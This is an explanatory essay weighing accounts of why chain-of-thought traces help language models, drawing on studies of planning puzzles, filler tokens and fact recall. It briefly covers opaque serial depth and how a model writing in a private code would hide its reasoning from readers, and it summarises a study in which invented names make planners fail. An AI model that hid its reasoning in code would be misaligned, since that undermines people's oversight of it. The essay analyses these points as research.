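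Training on short traces does not always limit how far a model can continue correctly. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a very simple model that learns to imitate gradient descent, which improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. The model is trained on examples K steps long and must then continue past K. Its success depends on φ = τ(K − 1), where τ is the number of training problems divided by the number of unknowns in each problem. If φ is greater than both 1 and 1/α, where α is the number of data points per unknown, the model learns the exact rule and can continue correctly past K. The simulations used two-step examples. With too little training, the error may level off or keep growing as the model builds on its own mistakes.

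Takanami and Pehlevan built most of the rule's form into the model, so it only had to learn one matrix. Language models don't have that form built in, so the result shows that a learner can escape the horizon but leaves open whether language models do.

### Whether the hypothesis could be refuted

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that what reasoning models do lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. It is hard to think of a test score that would refute this. Failure on renamed problems counts as evidence of retrieval, while success could come from a larger training corpus. The 2024 paper says that training a model on planning problems merely converts planning into memory-based retrieval, so improvement after training can't count against the hypothesis either. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem could not have been retrieved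 whole, but a determined defender of the hypothesis could describe it as a combination of pieces of older proofs.

Reasoning models have improved a lot in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results. The hypothesis would explain this, but we would expect the fastest progress in these fields whatever function the traces serve, because outcome rewards depend on checkable answers.

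Bubeck's claim that the model reasons as a human would is no easier to test. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) recommends moving the debate from vague notions of reasoning to measurable properties, and the cue hypothesis can be made more precise in this way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a trace might help with a factual question. It might make the model's guesses more varied so that one happens to be right, help the model recall a stored fact, or let it derive the answer from other facts. A trace that only aids recall should not help with facts the model never stored, which derivation can reach.

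The equivalent for mathematics would be to state in advance how close a problem must be to the training data for a cue to work, which Kambhampati has not done. His claim that models mostly don't learn the algorithm is more definite, and researchers can check it by looking inside a model, as Bai and colleagues did.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

The four accounts of why traces are useful differ on what should happen when researchers interfere with a trained model's trace or give the model unusual problems. The table gives the simplest version of each account.

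| Account | Irrelevant text replaces the trace | The trace gets longer | The problem is unfamiliar | Someone changes a step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning in text | The gain disappears | Helps if the problem needs more steps | The gain lasts if each step is familiar | The answer changes to match |
| Extra computation | The gain remains | Helps up to a point, whatever the words | No clear prediction | Little effect |
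| Retrieval cue | The gain shrinks, less so for related text | Little effect once the right material is there | The gain shrinks with distance from the training data | Little effect unless the change cues something else |
| Reasoning in hidden activations | Little effect | Little effect | No clear prediction | Little effect |

The prediction about irrelevant text supports Kambhampati less than it may appear to. A cue works through its content, so if a swapped trace helps as much as a relevant one, extra computation explains the result better than cueing does. He could reply that the format of the text is the cue, or that training on swapped traces gives their tokens a new use, but then the comparison with mumbling related words would explain little.

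The position paper makes a more distinctive suggestion about trace length than the one in the table. If the trace brings a problem closer to the training distribution, the trace's length should depend more on how unfamiliar the problem is than on how much computation it needs. An easy problem in a strange form should then get a long trace, and a laborious but common problem should get a short one.

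Testing models on unfamiliar problems can distinguish the two accounts only if researchers specify what is unfamiliar. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiments, intermediate steps helped when the combination of links was new but the individual links were well known. A retrieval-cue account that lets the model retrieve single steps predicts the same result, but this version of the account is hard to distinguish from reasoning in text.

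Changing a step could give the clearest result. Suppose a model listing the Catalan numbers has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and someone changes the 14 to 15. The Catalan rule multiplies the numbers in pairs from the two ends and adds the products, so a model that computes from the written numbers will get 15 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 15 = 44. If it writes 42, it may have remembered the Catalan sequence, worked out the answer in its activations, or silently corrected the error. But 1, 1, 2, 5, 15 is the start of another famous sequence, the Bell numbers, whose next term is 52. A model that answers 52 has most likely taken the altered text as a cue.

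## What success and failure on hard problems show

Kambhampati's group built much of its case on planning problems, because a program can check the answers exactly. A planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the classic example, blocks stand in stacks on a table, and the solver moves them one at a time into a given arrangement. The prompt states all the rules, so the solver doesn't need to have seen the puzzle before.

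### Planning problems with new names

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and it solved 210. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 succeeded. The researchers then renamed the actions and the facts about the blocks, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "ontable" became "planet". This left the logic unchanged, so a correct plan was still correct once its names were translated. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 renamed problems, and none when the names were random strings. The researchers concluded that its earlier successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change".

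Renaming may also impair people's reasoning somewhat, and the 50 participants never saw the renamed version. But unfamiliar names can't have been GPT-4's only problem. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) added a dictionary of the new names to the prompt. A model that could plan would only have to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back, and language models are good at translation. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% under the ordinary names.

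The same paper tested o1-preview, an early version of o1. The model solved 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with the misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that had ordinary names but needed plans of at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems changed to make the goal impossible, it correctly labeled 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. There, o1-preview solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

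Kambhampati's group wrote at the time that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner" rather than a retriever like earlier models, and guessed that it had some new way of selecting among possible traces. In 2025, after DeepSeek had published a comparable model that simply generates one token after another, the group went back to describing such models in terms of retrieval, and these scores were compatible with both descriptions.

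Newer models depend much less on the names. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave them to models without access to tools. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. GPT-4 and o1-preview had far easier problems, so only the last column allows even a rough comparison across all five models.

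| Model | Problems | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Successes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 600 | 210 | 0 | 100% |
| o1-preview | 600 | 587 | 224 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 360 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 of the 360 problems, whether they used ordinary or disguised names. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved more than that with ordinary names and nearly as many with disguised ones.

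In its traces, Gemini regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It lost 7 of 104 successes in those domains and 7 of 141 in the other four, where it should have done worse if recognition explained its success. This is fairly good evidence against simple recall, though Gemini may have recognized a domain without its trace showing it, and Google's developer interface returns only summaries of traces.

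Even after renaming, the rules of Blocksworld still describe stacks and tables. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) removed this physical picture too by rewriting Blocksworld as an abstract task about changing the links in a graph. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for large problems, although failures began at around 90 goal blocks and became consistent after 150. The conventional planner LAMA ran into trouble at about 25.

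No stack in these problems held more than one goal block, so the solver could simply clear whatever lay on top of each goal block and then build the tower. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each stack of the ordinary version, Gemini solved about as many problems as before (58%), but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Gemini seems to have learned one good procedure and to use a cruder one when the first doesn't apply.

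Meaningless or adversarial names can still greatly lower a model's success rate on planning problems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 problems with meaningless tokens. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. On Blocksworld, these names cut the success rate of DeepSeek-R1 from 89% to 33% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 92% to 40%.

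Yet when Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to work out what the names stood for, it got most of them right, and it could usually solve the translated problems. GPT-4 had failed even when given the translation. R1 could translate and plan separately, but often failed to do both at once. People have a similar but milder difficulty in the Stroop test, where they are slow to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in green, and this isn't taken to show that they can't name colors. Still, the result fits Kambhampati's view that words in the context act as cues, since misleading words would then cue the model wrongly.

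One recent result looks much worse for current models, probably because something in the setup held GPT-5.4 back. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of renamed Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. GPT-5.4 averaged just 28% over the paper's four sets of planning problems, two of which had ordinary names, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Another language model also did the grading, and its scores varied by several points between runs.

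### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on puzzles that can be made larger step by step. It used four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a checkers puzzle and a river crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the best known, the solver moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take at least 7 moves and 10 disks at least 1,023. In most experiments, each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

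On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size neither kind solved any. For Tower of Hanoi, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) puts the sharp decline at around eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the team had exposed the models' inference horizon.

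*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one is easy to determine, whereas a much shorter Blocksworld problem may offer many choices at every step. The comment also describes a small test in which several models were asked to write a program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens.

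The programs are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem, because programming textbooks routinely print the solution to Tower of Hanoi, and a model relying on retrieval would be expected to reproduce it. The objection about length is stronger. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which leaves about two tokens per move, so no model could have listed them all within the limit. But eight disks take only 255 moves, which fit easily. Small slips could explain a collapse at that size. With an uncorrected error in 1% of moves, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never, although such slips don't explain why the traces got shorter.

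The river puzzle has a separate flaw. Actors, each paired with an agent, must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. For more than three pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. Failures on those versions are therefore not evidence about the models' reasoning.

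OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in how older models were trained, said that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem, and thought the tests were worth repeating. The magazine gives no supporting figures. La Malfa and colleagues offer a partial retest on an earlier model, GPT-5-mini, which solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems without tools. Corrêa and colleagues also got a valid plan of 1,729 steps from GPT-5, which is more steps than the shortest solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. But GPT-5 solved only 34% of the La Malfa group's Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes through a maze) with corridors of 90 to 100 squares, so long tasks were still a weakness in 2025. Bubeck's claim fits the trend, but testing it would require running Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

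### The mathematics of 2026

Recent successes are much more impressive than puzzle scores. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in one shot. The magazine asked Bubeck whether OpenAI had used anything beyond the model's chain of thought, such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. He replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

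Other systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, do use Lean to check proofs. A proof from a system with a built-in checker is weaker evidence about traces than a proof from a single model working alone. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that today's systems succeed partly because ordinary software guides and verifies them.

A proof checker can turn a rare success into a dependable one. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 independent attempts, then 10,000 attempts have a 99.995% chance (1 − 0.999^10,000) of including at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify.

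However, a checker can only pick out a good attempt if the model produces one. In their 2023 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and had a program point out the errors in its plans, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them. When they did the same with 50 renamed problems, it solved 5. Verification may well account for part of what systems with checkers achieve. It explains much less about the unit distance proof if Bubeck's description is right, because the model then had to tell good steps from bad ones by itself. (One famous success doesn't give a success rate, though.)

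Kambhampati doesn't dispute the proof. "We are in wondrous times," he said of it. But he objects to treating success as an explanation, and there are good precedents for his caution. In the 1990s, a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov through brute-force search, which few people would call thinking like a grandmaster. More recently, Melanie Mitchell's group found that reasoning models could excel at analogy-like visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. Bubeck told the magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. That priority is sensible for someone who wants proofs, but it doesn't support his own claim that the model reasons as a human would, because that claim is about why the model can do what it does.

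### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line from it. The machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own because it only looks things up. If Block is right, whether behavior is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it, so no score by itself could prove that a model reasons.

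But nobody could build Block's machine, so scores are more informative in practice. In Blocksworld, five blocks can form 501 arrangements, so a table with one entry for every pair of starting and goal arrangements would need 501², or about 251,000, entries and would fit on a phone. Twenty blocks can form about 3.3 × 10²⁰ arrangements, so the table would need about 10⁴¹ entries. A model that reliably solves new twenty-block problems must have a method far more compact than a list of answers.

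Performance on hard problems can rule out some mechanisms if the problems are new and we know roughly how much the model can store. It can't distinguish between the compact methods that remain, because a model that searches, one that has learned a rule and one that pieces together fragments of old solutions could all get the same score.

### How much novelty retrieval can absorb

Kambhampati can accept all of this, since approximate retrieval never meant looking up finished answers. How much his account rules out depends on what the model is supposed to retrieve:

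- **A finished answer.** New problems with 20 or more blocks rule this out.
- **A known solution with different names.** Gemini's success on disguised problems that it apparently didn't recognize counts against this.
- **A general procedure, applied to new inputs.** Gemini's recipe of clearing the stacks and then building fits this well.
- **Single steps, combined in a new way.** Even the unit distance proof could fit this.

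Each version allows more novelty than the one before, so it rules out less. Under the last version, mathematicians retrieve too, because most proofs combine known results and techniques. The hard part is choosing which ones to use. If a proof uses ten results out of 1,000 in a particular order, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Finding a correct one requires a good way to tell promising steps from useless ones, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

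Similarity to existing text would often be a poor guide to that choice, because a famous problem usually stays open only if the familiar approaches have failed. Kambhampati could answer that reinforcement learning changes which continuations are likely. That is true, but a "likely" continuation is then whatever the trained model tends to write, and calling it retrieval no longer implies much about the training text.

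The retrieval account is clearer when stated as a prediction that success depends on familiar wording. This prediction fits GPT-4's planning well but fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly. When random strings replaced the names, GPT-4 failed every planning problem it had previously solved.

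## Whether content or extra computation does the work

If a trace helps only because each token adds another forward pass, a row of dots should help as much as a worked solution. Dots do help nearly as much on some tasks, but on others the network's architecture makes that impossible.

### Why one pass allows only so many steps in a row

A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, but it must run its layers in order because each layer works on the output of the one before. It can therefore do a huge number of computations at once but only a limited number in sequence.

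Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone describes three shuffles:

1. Swap the first and second cups: B A C D E
2. Swap the second and fifth cups: B E C D A
3. Move the first cup to the end: E C D A B

Suppose a model must track the order of a row of cups through a list of shuffles. If it writes down the new order after every shuffle, it only has to apply one shuffle at a time, however long the list, because it can read the previous order from its own text. If it answers at once, it must work through all the shuffles inside its layers. It could do this in fewer rounds by combining the shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, and then combining the results in the same way. Eight shuffles would then take 3 rounds, and 1,000 would take 10. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays fixed. Complexity theorists generally assume,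 though they haven't proved, that no method can handle lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this kind of task. Without a trace, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. Models that wrote out the partial results could solve it. A third group received the same partial results as extra targets during training but couldn't write them out before answering, and also failed. So the benefit came from having the results in the context, not just from richer training data. The third group did well on lists of moderate length when the task was adding numbers modulo 7, which splits easily into parallel parts.

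Li and colleagues also proved a general theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing roughly T tokens. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. To compute "the second input is true and the first is not", the model writes the NOT of the first input, then reads that value and the second input and writes their AND. Each written value becomes input to the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again.

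Without a reasoning trace, such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of manageable size with a fixed number of layers of gates, some of which can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. If the model also rounds every number to a fixed precision, as real models do, it can't even tell whether a very long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

How much a trace adds depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that a trace adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, while one that grows in proportion to the input is enough for problems like the cups. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that transformers with a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, roughly those an ordinary computer can solve in a practical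 amount of time. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), they can imitate any computer program if the trace has no length limit.

These theorems show what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. The 2023 paper points out that they don't show training will find that setting. The tokens also don't have to be readable to people, because the proofs work with any code the model can read back. The theorems therefore support the view of Levy and colleagues, that the trace is the state of a computation, as much as they support the view that it is reasoning in plain text. However, the proofs require tokens that vary with the results of the computation, so they don't apply to dots, which are always the same.

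### How much a model can do without writing

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. A simple operation, such as addition or multiplication, takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because you can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

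Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which makes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, which makes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which makes 1 + 2 = 3.

The depth is 9. The same kind of count for Google's open Gemma 3 models gives 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest at their maximum input lengths. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 sequential steps, though it lets the model do far more work in parallel.

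These figures are upper bounds, since a cleverer circuit might do the same job in fewer steps. The operations they count are also very small. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 sequential operations, so 11,662 operations amount to far fewer than 11,662 steps of a human argument. They are still plenty for short chains of reasoning that never appear in the text.

The count also depends on treating every written token as readable. If a model wrote in a private code, the opaque chain would run through the whole trace, multiplying its length by the number of tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a follow-up from November, proposes a more specific rule for which points in the computation count as natural language. Model design also affects the count. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that extra filler tokens enlarge a model's workspace, while running the layers repeatedly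 adds sequential steps. Those added steps would apply to OpenAI's Astra if Fortune's report about its recurrent depth is right.

### Dots in place of a trace

Early commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a model could learn to use them by training a small four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three digit strings in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

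On problems with 12 strings of three digits, the model scored 100% when filler dots came before its answer. Without them it scored 66%, which is close to chance, despite five times as many passes through the training data. It could solve lists of six strings without dots. On a second puzzle, counting matching pairs among disguised strings, the model scored 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

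But the model learned this only from a mixture of training examples, half with dots and half with a written list of the sums of all pairs. No sum in that list depends on any other, so the model could learn to compute them all at once, one at each dot. The next layer can then check at every dot whether some third string completes the pair, and the answer depends only on whether there is a match at any dot. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried written traces in which later steps depended on earlier results, but in eight of nine runs the skill did not carry over to the dots.

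A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so writing one sends no result back to the first layer. Later positions can read the activations at a dot, but each layer reads only from the layer below, so the information still has to pass through the same fixed number of layers. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proved that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise found that filler tokens allow more parallel computation but add no sequential steps. If the standard assumption holds, no number of dots would let a standard model track the cups through lists of every length.

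Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't seem enough to explain why dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' prompting experiment, though they think it does. A school word problem needs only a few steps, which could fit into a large model's layers, and newer models do benefit from filler in mathematics. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, answering fairly easy competition problems without a reasoning trace, improved from 45% to 51% when a meaningless sequence such as "1 2 3" came before the answer.

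In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two large open models that had no special training with filler. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on short chains of equations. Counting and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled versions of them helped less.

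The researchers could read intermediate values from the activations at the dots. These values formed across the layers in the same order as when the model answered directly, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. The researchers also copied the activations at the dots from one question into the model's run on another. On average, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely answers, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer. So the dots held information about the particular question, which a stock phrase serving only as a cue to do arithmetic would not. The equations form a chain, but it is short enough to compute within the model's layers.

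### Recalling a single fact

Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling to jog your memory fits factual questions best, and Gekhman and colleagues tested an idea very close to it. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without a trace. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified and half from EntityQuestions. Most are about a single fact, such as who a certain person is married to, so there is almost nothing to derive.

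The study measured pass@k, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in k attempts. A fact that comes up in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100, so pass@100 includes facts that the model rarely recalls. Reasoning traces raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. Questions labeled as complex gained no more than simple ones, but there were too few complex questions to be sure.

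To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt. The last three rows come from a separate analysis that left out 2.5% of the questions in the first set and 3.9% in the second.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
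| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| An ordinary trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| An ordinary trace that states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| An ordinary trace that states only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Repeating the sentence helped more than writing it once, so the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect the computational buffer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased up to about 2,000 tokens of repeated text and then declined. No length of repeated text matched real traces on their overall measure.

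That overall measure gives more weight to large values of k. On a single attempt, the meaningless text recovered roughly three quarters of the gain on one set and more than four fifths on the other, allowing for the slightly different questions. The content of the trace therefore seems to matter most for facts that the model rarely recalls. Variety could explain part of this, since real traces differ between attempts and the repeated sentence doesn't. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that variety was not the main reason thinking improves recall, but it compared thinking with direct answers, not with filler.

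The next experiment tested the content of the traces. A language model listed the facts in each trace and removed any that only repeated the question or revealed the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then received this list either in place of its trace or in the prompt with thinking switched off. In both cases, it did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the short list worked as well as keeping the full trace.

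For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without a reasoning trace, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". Its trace listed all ten kings. Gekhman and colleagues removed the statement about the tenth and gave the model the rest of the list, and it correctly answered Birendra. They call this effect factual priming. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, the model named the seventh king. The filter for removing answers let through facts that mentioned the answer without tying it to the question, so some lists may have contained a strong hint. But when the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the facts still helped, though less.

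This is the best evidence that intermediate tokens can act as retrieval cues in the literal sense. Naming nine kings makes the tenth king's name easier to recall, even though the nine don't logically imply the tenth. But this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the exact words barely matter.

Gekhman and colleagues also used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. A gap remained, but it appears to have been much smaller (the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference). The researchers didn't insert false facts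 into any traces, so the audit can't show that false facts caused the wrong answers. Some attempts may have gone wrong from the start, leading to both the false facts and the wrong answer.

Other results point to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* estimates that thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts a model has stored but can't produce directly, but only 5–15% of those it hasn't stored, which suggests that models mostly aren't deriving their answers. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recall facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. It argues that the right trace for recall is whatever brings back the memory, whether or not it is deductive or readable.

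### The same steps in more words

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares mathematical reasoning traces that differ in wording but follow the same steps. It pairs natural traces from 25 models so that both traces in a pair follow the same plan for the same question, but one is at least one and a half times as long as the other. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer trace made almost no difference for 13 independently trained reasoning models (−0.5 percentage points). It helped a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points. A few models without reasoning training gained more on school word problems, up to 7.9 points for Mistral-7B.

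When longer traces did outperform shorter ones, the extra text was more likely to contain checks of the result. Text that only elaborated on or restated a step made no difference in any family. But these traces already had enough tokens to carry out the plan, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with too few.

In a second experiment, which addresses that gap, Wang and Reid had a model rewrite correct solutions to school word problems at several lengths. They then cut the solutions off before the final step and gave them to six models. For example, a problem might describe a child who has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. A concise solution would contain little more than 6 + 8 = 14 and 14 − 5 = 9, while a verbose one would describe every purchase and gift in full sentences.

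A concise solution of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over no trace, depending on the model. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. A real explanation of similar length (139 words) beat the padded solution on all six models, by 2 to 25 points. Replacing a correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points.

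For these models, extra tokens without mathematical content did very little. This differs from what Brauer and colleagues found but doesn't directly contradict it, because the padding here was added to a nearly finished solution, when little computation remained. The models were also much smaller, and the ability to use filler may depend on size and training. Wrong steps, however, did hurt performance. The other accounts generally predict that changing a step would have little effect, so the simplest explanation is that the models used the steps they were given.

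Wording did matter somewhat. In another experiment, the researchers hid all the numbers in the rewritten traces, and the advantage of verbose versions roughly tripled. This makes sense because a concise solution without its numbers is almost empty, while a verbose one still includes who bought what and in which order.

### When writing out the steps hurts

The theorems suggest that traces should help most on problems that take many steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found the reverse in one setting. They built a set of 23 million statements in propositional logic with computer-checkable proofs, and trained models to say whether a statement is true or false. Some models learned to write the proof first, and others to answer directly. The models were trained on proofs up to the median length and tested on statements that needed longer ones.

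The title refers to the shapes of the tasks. A boule, a round loaf, stands for a task with many different statements that each need relatively few steps. A baguette stands for a task with little variety and long proofs. On the boules, models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered directly. On the baguettes, direct answers did better, by as much as 50 percentage points on a task about the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, the pigeons can't each have their own hole).

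In many of the failures, the model never finished writing. When they reached an answer, models that wrote proofs generally made fewer mistakes, so the steps could be useful even if their length sometimes kept a model from answering.

Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simpler task, where a one-layer transformer had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. With more separate chains, direct answers got rapidly worse at distances longer than those in training, but written traces kept working. With longer chains, the trace became a problem because the one relevant symbol was harder to pick out from a long list. Doubling the network's width let a model that answered directly handle chains twice as long, but one that wrote traces could handle chains only about 1.4 times as long.

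This doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about what a transformer could compute with perfect steps, not what it will learn. Also, a question can have a long proof without needing many steps to answer. The formal proof of a pigeonhole statement can be exponentially long, but counting shows that five pigeons don't fit into four holes. In the harder version used here, each pigeon may use only some of the holes, but matching pigeons to holes is still much quicker than writing the proof. The other baguette task amounts to checking whether an item appears in a list, which a transformer can do in parallel. A model that answers directly can find such shortcuts, while one trained to write proofs has to write out the whole proof.

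The models also had to copy the style of fixed proofs. A reasoning model trained with an outcome reward writes its own traces and can learn a shorter method, so the 50-point loss is probably better evidence about imposing a bad procedure than about reasoning models in general.

### Which account fits which task

No single account covers these results. The table sorts them by task.

| Task | Main result | Account it favors |
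| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching a list for matching strings | Dots can replace written steps after special training | Extra computation |
| One-step sums and short chains of equations | Dots help some large models without special training | Extra computation, carried out in hidden activations |
| Recalling a single fact | Meaningless text helps, and related facts help more | Extra computation and retrieval cue |
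| School word problems | Correct steps help a lot, padding hardly at all, and wrong steps hurt | Reasoning in text |
| Long sequences of dependent steps, such as the cups | The model must write down its results | Reasoning in text, or in a private code |
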